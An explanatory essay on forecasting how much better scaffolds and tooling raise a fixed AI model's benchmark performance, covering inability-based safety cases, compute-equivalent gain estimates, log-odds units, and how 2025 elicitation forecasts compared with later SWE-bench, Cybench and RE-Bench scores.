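# Forecasting how fast better agent tooling raises a fixed AI model's performance

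## What is being forecast, and in what units

An AI model's weights are the numbers, set during training, that determine how the model turns input into output. A model whose weights never change can still score higher on a test a year later, because people build better software around it. That software, called the scaffold (or "harness" in many sources), gives the model tools, manages the text the model receives, and runs the loop in which the model acts. Elicitation is the work of getting a model to show its full capability, and the elicitation gain is the rise in measured performance from better elicitation while the weights stay the same.

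The gains can be large. *Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (2026) cites scores for Claude 3.5 Sonnet of 33% with low elicitation and 62.2% with high elicitation on SWE-bench Verified, a set of software-engineering problems. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* estimates that some techniques improve performance as much as training with 5 to 20 times more computation, at under 1% of the cost. These figures measure the size of the gains, but a forecast must also estimate how fast they will come, which means estimating how much better a given model will do next year, and the year after, with tooling that nobody has built yet.

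### One task through the loop

*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes a small job in which a user asks Codex CLI, OpenAI's command-line coding agent, to add an architecture diagram to a project's README file. Codex places this request at the end of a longer prompt, after instructions written for the particular model, definitions of the available tools (a shell for running commands, a planning tool, web search and any tools the user has connected), a note on which folders the agent may write to, and the current directory.

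The model's first output contains a tool call with a shell command that prints the README. A model only produces text, so the scaffold has to run the command. It then appends the file's contents to the prompt and queries the model again. The loop repeats until an output contains no tool call, only a message telling the user that the diagram is in place. If the user replies that something is missing, the scaffold adds the reply to everything that came before and the loop resumes.

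The prompt grows with each pass, and one request may set off hundreds of tool calls, but a model can take in only a limited number of tokens (the units into which software splits text) at once. Codex therefore compacts a long conversation by replacing the history with a shorter list of items that represents it. In an early version the user had to type a command to trigger this, but OpenAI later made it automatic. An agent nearing the end of its context could then continue without help, with no change to the model's weights. Tooling also affects cost. Codex once listed user-connected tools in an inconsistent order, and this bug prevented the caching that makes repeated prompts cheaper.

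Scaffolds vary in how much they add. ReAct, one of the simplest, is little more than a loop in which the agent acts, sees the result and acts again. *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026), from METR, an organisation that measures what AI agents can do, contrasts ReAct with Triframe, which calls an advisor subagent before every action. More elaborate scaffolds draw several answers and take a majority vote, call other models, or have the model criticise its own work. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026), a survey, describes the general case as a scaffold Σ that changes from one version to the next while the model's parameters θ stay fixed (θₜ₊₁ = θₜ). It describes such changes to the scaffold as typically fast, reversible and specific to a task.

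### Why a claim of inability can fail later

Developers sometimes argue that a model is safe to release because it cannot do a specified dangerous thing, regardless of safeguards. *Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl and colleagues, 2024) sets out such an inability argument for cyberattacks. The developer aims to show that the model would not raise a technical non-expert to the level of a cybersecurity apprentice in finding and exploiting weaknesses in critical infrastructure. Evaluators cannot test this directly, so they use capture-the-flag exercises, in which the solver has to find a string hidden in a target system. They set a threshold based on what people at each skill level can do, then test the model. If the model scores below the threshold, and the evaluators have elicited its abilities properly, the developer concludes that it lacks the dangerous ability.

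The conclusion is about the model, but the score measures the model together with the scaffold that the evaluators had that month. A better scaffold can push the score over the threshold without any change to the weights. *Safety Cases* (2024), a general treatment of such arguments, states the missing premise: the system must remain incapable throughout its deployment, even as it learns or as people modify it. The paper gives chain-of-thought prompting, in which a model writes out its reasoning before answering, as an example of an advance that substantially raised what models could do. It also warns that testers will probably not find the best scaffold for a given task. Part of any later rise may therefore come from tooling that existed at release but that the evaluators missed, and part from tooling invented afterwards, and a series of scores alone does not separate the two.

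Better tooling may come from the developer, which keeps improving its product between rounds of tests. METR (2024) gives this as one reason for adding a margin to test results. Customers are another source. Goemans and colleagues point out that a technically skilled attacker could use a ready-made library to build an agent around a model, and that the agent could be more capable than the attacker working through a chat window.

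In both cases, while the weights stay on the developer's computers, the developer can monitor what people build and withdraw the model if it becomes dangerous. *Safety Cases* accepts this kind of monitoring as an alternative to a margin, provided that the weights are secure. Monitoring is imperfect, though. Goemans and colleagues suggest following public leaderboards to see what enhancements others use, but concede that some actors have reasons to keep their improvements private.

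A developer cannot control what people do with weights they have stolen or downloaded. Others can copy and redistribute an open model, so its developer cannot effectively take it offline, and any claim that the model is unable to do something has to hold against whatever tooling appears for as long as anyone keeps a copy. Anyone with the weights can also change them by fine-tuning the model, which means training it further on chosen examples. A forecast for a fixed model leaves out fine-tuning, so it probably understates the risk from a stolen copy. The developer's own scaffold may also leak. Gundlach, Brown and colleagues note in *Just a Wrapper?* (2026) that the scaffold behind Claude Code, Anthropic's coding product, leaked by accident in March 2026.

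Developers usually allow for later enhancements with a safety buffer, a gap between the measured score and the danger threshold, but they need a forecast to decide how large it should be. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored one developer's framework at 25% for explaining how it allows for these enhancements, and called for more detail on any forecasting behind its buffer.

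### Model year and tooling year

*Forecasting future gains due to post-training enhancements*, a March 2024 working paper by Lifland, Becker and Campos, presents the problem as a grid. The columns are model years, the rows are tooling years, and each cell gives the performance of that year's model with that year's tooling. The scores are invented for illustration.

| | 2024 model | 2026 model |
|---|---|---|
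| **2024 tooling** | 30% | 60% |
| **2026 tooling** | 38% | 70% |

The left-hand column shows one fixed model scoring 30% with tooling from its own year and 38% with tooling two years newer. This gain is the quantity being forecast. The top row shows the gain from newer models with the same tooling, from 30% to 60%. The diagonal, from 30% to 70%, combines newer models and newer tooling.

Most public trend lines follow the table's diagonal, because people normally test the newest model with the newest tooling. *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (2025), for instance, forecasts the performance of the best-known model at a given time. The 38% in the lower left cell can't be recovered from such a series. Subtracting the gain along the top row from the gain along the diagonal doesn't recover it either, because the result is the 10 points that the new tooling added for the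 2026 model, and it added only 8 for the 2024 model. This dependence of a scaffold's benefit on the model is called a model-scaffold interaction, and it may be stronger in real data than in this table.

People also have the least reason to fill the lower left cell, because few builders tune new tooling for a model that its developer has already replaced. Lifland and colleagues expect researchers to increasingly look for enhancements that suit bigger models, which would make diminishing returns on any one older model hard to see. They call for experiments that keep the base model fixed and run a benchmark over many combinations of enhancements. This is conceptually a simple loop, but they expect practical problems.

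Comparing several scaffolds on one model helps measure the effect of tooling, but it gives a spread of scores rather than a rate of improvement. *Audit the Scaffold, Not the Checkpoint* (2026) proposes a ladder of scaffolds for coding agents. It starts with no tools, then adds the ability to run tests, then code search. At the top, the agent can write tools during a run and keep them for later rounds. The proposal rightly holds both the model and the tasks fixed. But the rungs differ in what the agent has access to, and estimating a yearly rate requires knowing when each set of tools dates from. Gundlach and colleagues have a much larger set of real scores, but acknowledge that they too have too little data over time to show how scaffolds have improved.

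Each column of the grid also needs a spending rule, because a scaffold that makes a thousand attempts at each task may beat one that makes a single attempt, even if it is no better designed. Lifland and colleagues count an enhancement only if it costs at most 10% of the original training cost and at most 100 times the original cost of running the model. They call these limits very arbitrary. Their definition includes fine-tuning, so their estimates cover more than scaffold changes.

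### Percentage points and log-odds

Suppose new tooling raises one model's success rate from 30% to 38% and another's from 87% to 95%. Both gain 8 percentage points, but the first model's failures fall by about a ninth, from 70 tasks in a hundred to 62, while the second's fall by more than three-fifths, from 13 to 5.

Log-odds reflect the difference. The odds of success are successes divided by failures, or p / (1 − p) for a success rate p. The log-odds are the natural logarithm of the odds.

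| Rise | Odds before | Odds after | Log-odds before | Log-odds after | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% to 38% | 30/70 = 0.429 | 38/62 = 0.613 | −0.847 | −0.490 | 0.36 |
| 87% to 95% | 87/13 = 6.69 | 95/5 = 19.0 | 1.901 | 2.944 | 1.04 |

On this scale, the second gain is nearly three times the first. Gundlach and colleagues use the scale for their own comparisons because a score cannot exceed 100%, and a one-point gain near 100% often reflects a larger improvement in ability than the same gain in the middle of the range.

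The choice of units can determine whether gains appear to shrink as models improve. If tooling adds exactly 0.36 to any model's log-odds of success, it raises a model at 30% to 38%, but a model at 87% only to about 90.5%. The gain is less than half as large for the stronger model in percentage points, but the same for both in log-odds.

The choice of unit also changes the dates in a forecast, especially at the low scores used to support claims that a model can't do something. Suppose the danger threshold is 50% on some set of tasks, the model scores 5%, and the forecaster has seen tooling raise a similar model's score from 30% to 38% in a year. If the model gains eight percentage points a year, it would reach the threshold in under six years. If it gains 0.36 in log-odds a year, it would take a little over eight. The same observation supports both forecasts, and deciding which is more accurate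 requires evidence on how gains behave at low scores.

Log-odds are overly sensitive to small changes in scores near 0% and 100%, and are undefined at those two scores. On a test of 100 tasks, one more success raises the log-odds by 0.04 when the score is 50% and by 0.23 when it is 95%, so near the top a lucky run or a few faulty tasks can look like a large gain in ability. Two other units avoid raw scores. Compute-equivalent gain is the factor by which training computation would have to grow to give the same improvement. Time horizon is the length of task a model completes at a stated success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human.

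### Three views of the rate

Lifland, Becker and Campos think the gains from better tooling grow at a rate that can be estimated, though they call their own estimate very rough and the data insufficient.

METR's measurements are the main support for the view that the gains from better tooling are small, and that they shrink once a developer has trained a model well. In 2026, METR measured the time horizons of Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5 and found that neither Claude Code nor Codex beat METR's default scaffolds.

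Gundlach and colleagues argue that no single rate exists, because the effect of better tooling depends heavily on the combination of model, scaffold and task. On GAIA, a benchmark for general assistants, switching from one scaffold to another raised some models' scores and lowered others.

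## The case for a steady rate, measured in training compute

Forecasters already express two sources of AI progress as yearly growth rates. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) gives about 4.5 times a year for training compute (the computation used to train a leading model) and roughly 3 times a year for better training algorithms. Both figures multiply the same quantity, so together they come to more than 10 times a year. If forecasters can also express better tooling as a multiplier on training compute, they can project it forward as a third growth rate for a model whose weights no longer change.

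The case for a steady rate rests on how post-training enhancements accumulate. These are techniques that improve a model after its main training, including scaffolds, prompts, tools and fine-tuning. They take little computation to develop, so many people can look for them. Researchers improve on earlier techniques, and a single model can use several together. If new techniques keep arriving at an even pace, and each multiplies the gains from those before it, the total gain grows exponentially, as training compute does.

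### Converting gains into training compute

The unit for this comparison, compute-equivalent gain, comes from the December 2023 study by Davidson, Denain, Villalobos and Bas, which is also the source of Epoch AI's estimate of gains worth 5 to 20 times more training. A technique's compute-equivalent gain is C′/C, where C is the training compute of a model that uses the technique and C′ is the estimated training compute that a model without it would need to reach the same score. Ideally, both models come from the same family and were trained as efficiently as their compute allows.

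Davidson and colleagues searched published papers, rather than running experiments, for cases in which a small model with an enhancement beat a larger model without it. In one paper, a model wrote 100 answers to each maths word problem, and a second model, the verifier, picked the answer most likely to be correct. A model with 6 billion parameters (weights) and a verifier outscored a 175-billion-parameter model without one. The larger model had taken about 26 times as much compute to train, so the gain from the verifier, measured in training compute, was at least 26-fold.

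Where they found no such pair, they interpolated. Another team trained its verifier on human judgements of every reasoning step, which raised a maths score 8 percentage points above the score with a verifier trained only on final answers. Using about 200 times more training compute had raised the score by 20 points. If scores rise in proportion to the logarithm of compute, an 8-point gain is equivalent to multiplying training compute by 200^(8/20), or about 8.

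The study sorts enhancements into five kinds, each with an example below.

| Kind | Example | Compute-equivalent gain | One-time cost, as a share of training compute | Cost of running the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tools | Toolformer, a model fine-tuned to use a calculator, a search engine and other tools | Over 20 on questions about facts, maths and dates | About 0.1% | Unchanged |
| Prompting | Chain of thought | Over 9 on many benchmarks | None | 10 times |
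| Scaffolding | LATS, an agent that explores and scores many possible sequences of actions | Over 10 on programming problems | None | About 80 times |
| Solution choice | A verifier that rates 100 answers | Over 26 on maths problems | About 0.05% | 200 times |
| Data | Fine-tuning a small model on a larger model's explanations | About 10 on a range of benchmarks | About 2.5% | Unchanged |

Most of the techniques had a gain above 5, and many were above 20. Epoch AI's summary of the study gives 5 to 30 as the typical range. The gains varied widely from task to task. For example, Toolformer did no better at translation, even though it had a translation tool.

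Some of the largest gains reflect the benchmark more than the technique. One team fine-tuned a model on carefully cleaned scientific papers and had it take a majority vote over many answers. Davidson and colleagues fitted a line to scores against the logarithm of compute, and calculated that the gain was equivalent to multiplying training compute by 6 on one set of maths problems and by 1,200,000 on a harder set. They considered some of these figures implausibly high. When extra training barely raises a score, matching even a modest improvement would take an enormous amount of compute. Lifland and colleagues raise the same problem, and note that the gain could be infinite on a test where larger models do worse.

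The unit is also hard to apply to scaffolds, which matter most for a model with fixed weights. A model without a scaffold can't run code or browse the web, so many agent tasks have no baseline to compare against. The study lacked the data to give a figure for two of its three scaffolding entries. Its only scaffolding figure, for LATS, comes from HumanEval, a set of short programming problems that a model can attempt without a scaffold. On HumanEval, GPT-3.5 with LATS beat GPT-4 with ordinary prompting.

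These estimates measure how much each technique adds, but not how quickly the total grows. Davidson and his co-authors left that to future work and suggested that a growth rate would help developers design safety buffers.

### From dated techniques to a yearly slope

Lifland and colleagues published such a rate on 8 March 2024 in work for SaferAI, which assesses the risks of advanced AI models. They listed 19 techniques, mostly from the earlier study and dated from May 2020 to October 2023, and estimated the total gain available at each date.

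Their estimates are for an "average task", because a technique that helps with programming may do nothing for another dangerous ability. They grouped the most relevant benchmarks into maths, coding, question answering, common-sense reasoning and collections of many tests. As a rough rule, they counted a gain in only one group at a fifth of its value. For WebGPT, a version of GPT-3 fine-tuned to use a web browser, they multiplied a gain of 20 on question answering by two-fifths to get 8. This is a generous way to average a multiplier, because if browsing is worth 20 times more compute on two groups of tasks and nothing on the other three, the geometric mean is 20^(2/5), or about 3.3.

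Lifland and colleagues adjusted most of the other figures by judgement. LATS had a gain of about 20 on HumanEval and about 400 on HotpotQA, a benchmark of multi-step questions. They used 20. Lowering the figures partly corrects for researchers' tendency to publish results on the benchmarks where their technique does best, but they warn that the figures may still be too high for typical tasks.

Techniques of the same kind often produce some of the same improvement, so multiplying their gains would count that part twice. To correct for this overlap, they raised the smaller gain to a power between 0 and 1, using lower powers for greater overlap. Giving a model a few solved examples had a gain of 26, and chain of thought had a gain of 3. They guessed a power of 0.5, so the total for prompting became 26 × 3^0.5, or 45. LATS had a gain of 20, which raised the total for scaffolding from 7 to 20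 × 7^0.4, or 44.

A similar discount applies when the five kinds are combined. Lifland and colleagues sort the five running totals from largest to smallest, C₀ to C₄, and choose a constant M between 0 and 1:

Total gain = C₀ × C₁^M × C₂^(M²) × C₃^(M³) × C₄^(M⁴)

The largest total counts in full, and each smaller one counts for less. The formula multiplies all five totals when M is 1, which assumes the five kinds don't overlap, and counts only the largest when M is 0. The table applies the formula to the running totals for October 2023, using the authors' preferred value of 0.6 and then 0.3.

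| Kind | Running total | Power when M = 0.6 | Contribution | Power when M = 0.3 | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data | 169 | 1 | 169 | 1 | 169 |
| Solution choice | 161 | 0.6 | 21.1 | 0.3 | 4.59 |
| Prompting | 45 | 0.36 | 3.94 | 0.09 | 1.41 |
| Scaffolding | 44 | 0.216 | 2.26 | 0.027 | 1.11 |
| Tools | 16 | 0.1296 | 1.43 | 0.0081 | 1.02 |
| **Total gain** | | | **about 45,500** | | **about 1,240** |

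At 0.8, which Lifland and colleagues also consider defensible, the total is about 2.4 million. The same list of techniques can thus give totals that differ by a factor of almost 2,000, depending on a number nobody has measured. Lifland and colleagues call their choice of 0.6 arbitrary. They based it on arguments about overlap, checks of a few combinations and their guesses for individual techniques.

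They had little evidence to go on, because few papers report the effect of combining many enhancements. In one exception, on HotpotQA, they estimated gains of 4x for ReAct alone, 400x for LATS alone and about 1,850x for the two together, slightly more than the 1,600x they would expect without any overlap. This surprised them, because they had assumed that LATS largely replaced the simple ReAct loop. The finding favours a high value of M, but it is a single result on a benchmark that may suit scaffolds unusually well.

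When M was 0.6, a straight line fitted to the logarithm of the total at each date had a slope equivalent to tenfold growth a year. The slope varies much less than the total.

| M | Orders of magnitude a year | Growth in one year | Growth in six months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.6 | 4 times | 2 times |
| 0.45 | 0.8 | 6.3 times | 2.5 times |
| 0.6 | 1.0 | 10 times | 3.2 times |
| 0.8 | 1.6 | 40 times | 6.3 times |

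Over six months, the estimates range from twofold to a little over sixfold. A developer planning for that period could allow for the upper figure. Over two years, the same slopes give a range of 16-fold to almost 1,600-fold, which is too wide to plan around.

Fairly large errors in single entries also change the slope little. For instance, the running total for data enhancements jumps from 30 to 134 when the list reaches models that generate their own fine-tuning data. The list gives this technique a power of 0, so the total should have stayed at 30, and the increase is unexplained. Carrying 30 forward reduces the final data total from 169 to 38 and the combined gain from about 45,500 to 19,400. But average growth between May 2020 and October 2023 falls only from 0.95 to 0.84 orders of magnitude a year. This is the best argument for trusting the slope more than the totals. Forecasters don't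 need the exact gain from each technique if the errors in the estimated gains are unrelated to the techniques' dates.

### How much of the slope applies to a fixed model

All the techniques listed under tools and data involve fine-tuning, so they change the model's weights. Removing both categories leaves solution choice, prompting and scaffolding, with a combined gain of about 6,200 times when M is 0.6. Average growth from May 2020 then falls from nearly 9 times a year to about 5 times, or about 0.7 orders of magnitude. This lower figure still includes gains from training separate verifier models.

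Scaffolding contributes a small part of the combined gain. Its cumulative gain is 44, but the formula reduces this to a factor of 2.26 because scaffolding ranks fourth. Removing scaffolding would lower the combined gain only from about 45,500 to about 25,500, because tools would then move up a place in the ranking. Scaffolding's own gain rose from 2 in July 2022 to 44 in October 2023, slightly more than an order of magnitude a year. But a single technique, LATS, accounts for more than half of that rise on a logarithmic scale, so the trend is weak evidence of a steady rate.

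LATS also needs far more inference compute, the computation used each time the model runs. Lifland and colleagues estimate that it needs 80 to about 168 times as much on HumanEval, and that the verifier that rates 100 answers multiplies inference compute by 200, though their own definition allows an increase of at most 100 times. They acknowledge that spending on enhancements was generally rising, so their slope overstates how fast performance would improve on a constant budget. But they probably missed or couldn't quantify many enhancements, which would make the slope too low. They expect these errors to roughly cancel but have no measurements to support that.

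The series also combines gains measured on different models, because researchers generally tested each technique on a model available to them at the time. Davidson and colleagues point out that chain of thought usually helps larger models more. A technique's compute-equivalent gain can therefore rise as models grow, even if nobody improves the technique.

*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) deals with the same problem in the algorithms used for initial training. It replaces the single multiplier with a function of compute, f(C). If an older algorithm needs compute C to reach some score, the newer one needs only C/f(C). According to Anson Ho's February 2026 article for Epoch AI, *The least understood driver of AI progress*, the paper's experiments compared the same two designs, a modern Transformer and an older kind of network, at different scales. The Transformer's advantage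 was 6.3 times for a small training run and 26 times for a run 30 times larger. If tooling behaves similarly, some of the growth in the SaferAI series came from larger models, and the owner of a fixed model would not receive it.

The gains available to a fixed model may also be limited. Lifland and colleagues think it would be practically impossible to find enhancements that make GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model, as good as GPT-4 at competitive programming. They take this to limit GPT-2's gain on that task to less than 4 orders of magnitude of training compute. At 1 order of magnitude a year, the gain would pass that limit within four years, so the rate has to fall at some point, though their data can't show when.

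Because of these problems, the authors advise against relying on their own unit, particularly for long forecasts. They tentatively recommend tracking raw performance instead, on benchmarks relevant to dangerous abilities where possible. A forecaster who did this would lose the common scale that lets a compute-based estimate combine results from different tests. But the forecast would apply directly to the score that a developer compares with a danger threshold, and the forecaster wouldn't have to guess how much training that score is equivalent to.

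### Estimates since 2024

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out how the company manages the risks of its models, includes an informal estimate that post-training enhancements are worth a tripling of training compute each year. That is about 1.7 times over six months, below even the lowest SaferAI slope. Epoch AI notes that Anthropic gives no reasoning for the figure.

*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* nevertheless uses it to raise its estimate of yearly progress from over 10 times to over 30 times. Over the 2.75 years between GPT-3 and GPT-4, Anthropic's rate gives a gain of roughly 20 times, while SaferAI's central rate gives about 560. The paper also warns that nearly all the enhancements in Epoch AI's 2023 study date from 2022 and 2023, a short period for projecting a trend.

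Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models*, an August 2025 article by Ho and Arden Berg, applied the unit to a more recent advance. Reasoning models such as OpenAI's o1 are trained further to work through a problem at length before answering. Ho and Berg fitted a curve to the scores of earlier GPT models against their training compute, and used it to estimate that GPT-4o would have needed about 9 times as much training compute to match o1 on GPQA Diamond, a set of PhD-level science questions. Their estimates for other tests and models mostly fell between 1 and 100 times, with a central value of around 10.

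Reasoning training changes a model's weights, so most of this work measures something other than better tooling. One comparison keeps the weights fixed, because Claude 3.7 Sonnet can answer with or without "extended thinking", which lets it write out more reasoning first. Ho and Berg attribute about half of its gain over Claude 3.5 Sonnet to reasoning training and half to the longer thinking. If the total gain is 10 times, each is worth a little over 3 times, because the two gains multiply. But extended thinking made the model write 10 to 20 times as many tokens, so this gain came largely from a bigger budget. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* asks developers to account for this difference between models, because users of reasoning models can often get better results by spending more on inference.

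Nobody appears to have published the fixed-model experiments that Lifland and colleagues were planning. When Ho collected published estimates of software progress in February 2026, his entries for post-training were the 2023 study, Anthropic's informal figure and his own work with Berg. None of the three tracks one fixed model over several years of new tooling. Ho concluded that companies had published too little about the compute they use in post-training to calculate a reliable growth trend.

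## Forecasting benchmark scores at low and high elicitation

Forecasters can skip the conversion into training compute and extrapolate benchmark scores directly, as Lifland and colleagues recommended. *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities*, which Pimpale, Højmark, Scheurer and Hobbhahn published in February 2025, does this with two curves, one for agents that use a simple scaffold and one for the best agents reported. The gap between the curves on a given date estimates the elicitation gain for that date's leading models. The forecasts run to early 2027, so forecasters can already compare part of them with real scores.

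### From release date to benchmark score

Pimpale and his co-authors compared six methods. Each starts from either a model's release date or the compute used to train it. Two predict a benchmark score directly, and the other four first predict a general measure of capability and then convert it into a score.

They tried two such measures, PC-1 and Elo. PC-1 (the first principal component) is a weighted combination of a model's scores on many benchmarks, and earlier research found that it accounts for about 80% of the variation in those scores. Elo is a rating from Chatbot Arena, a website where users see answers from two models and pick the one they prefer. The site calculates ratings from these choices, much as chess organisations calculate players' ratings from game results.

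The method they chose for their forecasts goes from release date to Elo to benchmark score, using two equations:

z = cx + d

y = σ(ez + f)

Here x is the release date, z is the Elo rating and y is the benchmark score as a fraction. The function σ(t) = 1/(1 + e^(−t)) is an S-shaped curve between 0 and 1. The values of c and d come only from frontier models, meaning those that no earlier model had beaten. The values of e and f come from all models, because the authors expect the relationship between Elo and score to be the same at the frontier as elsewhere.

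Combining the equations gives ln(y/(1 − y)) = ecx + (ed + f). The left-hand side is the log-odds of success, so the method assumes that they rise by a constant ec each year. Fitting an S-curve directly to release dates makes the same assumption, so going through Elo only changes which data determine the slope.

The authors tested the six methods on 38 models with known Elo ratings, using the models' scores on six benchmarks from the Open LLM Leaderboard, including tests of maths, science and following instructions. They sorted the models by release date into four groups of about equal size. They fitted each method to the first group and used it to predict the second, then fitted it to the first two and predicted the third, and so on. The table gives the typical (root-mean-square) error for frontier models, in percentage points.

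| Route to the score | Starting from training compute | Starting from release date |
|---|---|---|
| Direct | 11.9 | 12.5 |
| Through Elo | 19.7 | 9.5 |
| Through PC-1 | 10.5 | 8.2 |

The route from release date through PC-1 had the smallest error. But PC-1 requires scores on a whole set of benchmarks, which aren't available for every leading model, and developers had mostly stopped publishing training compute. Almost all leading models have an Elo rating, so the forecasts use the second-best route, from release date through Elo.

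This test offers limited support for the forecasts. Some of its prediction periods lasted only two months, while the forecasts for January 2026 were made almost a year ahead. The six benchmarks also consist of questions that a model answers without a scaffold, so the test can check whether the method predicts progress in models, but not whether it predicts how much a better scaffold adds.

### What counts as low and high elicitation

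The low-elicitation curve uses the same custom scaffold for every model. The scaffold provides a Bash shell, a Python shell and a tool for viewing and editing files. A run ends after 50 messages or 2 million tokens. If the model runs out of context, the scaffold deletes the oldest messages other than the instructions. It doesn't generate several answers and pick the best, and it has no prompts written for a particular benchmark.

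The high-elicitation curve uses the best scores on public leaderboards. The agents behind these scores often have more tools, use more inference compute, or have separate prompts for finding a bug, writing tests and trying again. These agents also differ from one another, so the curve doesn't hold tooling constant. On SWE-bench Verified, for example, Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 33% with the paper's simple scaffold (low elicitation) and 62.2% in the best leaderboard entry known to use that model (high elicitation).

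The curves are based on few data points. The low-elicitation curves for SWE-bench Verified and for Cybench, a set of professional capture-the-flag tasks, each use 17 models. The high-elicitation curves add leaderboard results to those 17 scores, so the two curves for each benchmark are not independent. The RE-Bench curve uses METR's scores for eight models on seven open-ended problems in machine-learning research. METR had put little effort into elicitation and nobody had published high-elicitation scores, so RE-Bench has only a low-elicitation curve.

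### The forecasts against the scores

The next table compares the forecasts for January 2026 with the best scores for models released by the end of 2025. A RE-Bench score of 1 matches human experts, and scores can exceed 1.

| Benchmark | Low-elicitation forecast | High-elicitation forecast | Best score in a minimal scaffold | Best score overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 54% | 87% | 76.8% | 80.9% |
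| Cybench | 55% | 66% | No comparable figure | 82% |
| RE-Bench | 0.73 | None | No comparable figure | 1.13 |

The minimal-scaffold score for SWE-bench Verified comes from the benchmark's maintainers, the SWE-bench team, who run every model in mini-SWE-agent, a plain ReAct loop with a Bash shell as its only tool. Willison's *SWE-bench February 2026 leaderboard update* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.5, a model from November 2025, came first with 76.8%, slightly ahead of the newer Opus 4.6. Vals AI's *SWE-bench Verified*, a separate set of runs with the same scaffold, gives Opus 4.5 a score of 76.4%.

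Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* provides the best overall scores. It compares the survey predictions of 421 forecasters with the year-end results.

The gap between the low- and high-elicitation scores on SWE-bench Verified was about 4 percentage points, compared with a forecast of 33. With only 500 tasks, each score has a standard error of almost 2 points, so the true gap could be anywhere from close to zero to 9 points, which is still far below the forecast.

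Most of the error came from the low-elicitation curve. Its forecast was almost 23 points too low, more than twice the method's typical error in the earlier test, while the high-elicitation forecast was only 6 points too high. In July 2025, SWE-bench had already announced a score of 65% for mini-SWE-agent, above the level forecast for the following January. The forecast curve rises by roughly 1 in log-odds a year, so it would have reached 76.8% only in early 2027, about a year after simple agents did.

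Other forecasters also expected the best score to rise faster than it did. The survey's median forecast for the end of 2025 was 88%. According to AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, the AI 2027 scenario predicted 85% by the middle of 2025, when the best actual score was 74.5%.

The actual gap was also small in log-odds, at 0.25, compared with a forecast of 1.74. For Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the gap between 33% and 62.2% is 1.2 in log-odds. If better tooling had added the same 1.2 in log-odds to Opus 4.5's 76.8% in the minimal scaffold, the best score would have been about 92%.

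The forecasts for later dates also had the two curves too far apart. The forecast date for the best agents to reach 90% on SWE-bench Verified was around March 2026, with a 95% interval from October 2025 to September 2027. For agents with simple scaffolds, it was January 2028, nearly two years later. By late May 2026, Steel.dev's *SWE-bench Verified*, a tracker of published scores, listed Claude Mythos at 93.9%, which is consistent with the first forecast. But by September, Vals AI had ten models at 92% or more in the minimal scaffold, at least 16 months earlier than the second forecast. Defects in the benchmark make such high scores hard to interpret, but the defects affect both kinds of agent.

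On Cybench, the best score was 16 points above the high-elicitation forecast. The authors had predicted a gap of only 11 points between simple and elaborate agents, which they thought was probably because few people had yet tried to improve elicitation on this benchmark. Later work on scaffolds could therefore explain part of the unexpected rise, but so could better models. Separating the two would require a score from a simple scaffold at the same date. The survey's median forecast of 62% was also far too low, so the error wasn't unique to this method.

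RE-Bench tests only the low-elicitation forecast, which was also too low. Agents were expected to match human experts around December 2026, with a 95% interval from August 2025 to May 2033. Gemini 3 Pro passed that level about a year early with a score of 1.13, but that score covers only five of the seven tasks. The highest achievable score ranges from about 1.25 on one task to 2.53 on another, so leaving out two tasks could noticeably change the average.

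### Why simple agents did better than expected

The authors warned that their method left out growth in inference compute. Nearly all the models they used predated reasoning models, and only one of the high-elicitation scores came from an agent using o1. They expected this omission to make the forecasts too low, possibly even the high-elicitation ones. On SWE-bench Verified, it was the low-elicitation forecast that turned out too low.

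Reasoning models are a plausible explanation. In early 2025, an agent that tried several approaches and checked its work often needed a scaffold to organise those steps. A reasoning model can do some of this on its own, so it may perform well in a simple loop and gain less from an elaborate scaffold. The benchmark results are consistent with this explanation but don't establish it, because developers were also training models more heavily on coding and other agent tasks.

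The explanation also exposes a problem with the comparison. The low-elicitation scaffold excluded the kind of extra inference that o1 uses. Opus 4.5 scored 76.8% with a minimal scaffold, but the run used a high reasoning setting and therefore more inference compute. Some of the elicitation that would have counted in the high curve had become part of the model's normal operation.

Simple scaffolds have improved too. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* reports that scores rose significantly when Epoch AI upgraded its simple scaffold, test environments and token limits in February 2026. The SWE-bench team warns that results from versions 1 and 2 of mini-SWE-agent may not be comparable, because version 1 extracts commands from the model's text and version 2 uses the model's built-in tool-calling format.

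The paper's scaffold also limits each run to 2 million tokens and 50 messages. In Vals AI's runs, Opus 4.5 averaged about 1 million tokens per task and GPT-5.2 averaged 2.09 million. If both token counts use the same method, the token cap would have cut off many of GPT-5.2's runs, and the message cap might have stopped others. The late-2025 models might therefore have scored lower in this scaffold than in mini-SWE-agent, which would make the forecast error smaller than 23 points. The paper's code is public, so anyone could check this by running Opus 4.5 in the original scaffold.

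It is harder to find out which of the method's two equations failed. Models may have gained Elo faster than the straight line predicted, or agents may have improved at coding more than their Elo ratings would suggest. Google's *A new era of intelligence with Gemini 3* gives Gemini 3 Pro a rating of 1501, but putting that number into the second equation wouldn't show which one failed. Elo ratings measure a model against the others in the same pool, and the authors warn that the ratings can shift as new models join. The ratings also come from Chatbot Arena users voting on answers in a chat, so training that mainly improves an agent's use of tools could raise its SWE-bench score with little effect on its rating.

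### The distance between curves and the gain for a fixed model

Both curves follow the newest models, so neither shows how better tooling raises one fixed model's score. In a grid with model years as columns and tooling years as rows, the low-elicitation curve roughly follows the top row, where only the model changes, and the high-elicitation curve follows the diagonal, where the model and the tooling both change. A fixed model's scores would run down a single column.

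A shrinking gap between the two curves therefore doesn't mean that older models have stopped benefiting from new tooling. The best models of late 2025 may have gained only about 4 points from better tooling because their training had already taught them to do much of what a scaffold does. Claude 3.5 Sonnet had no such training, and a scaffold from 2026 might raise its score well above 62.2% without changing either curve.

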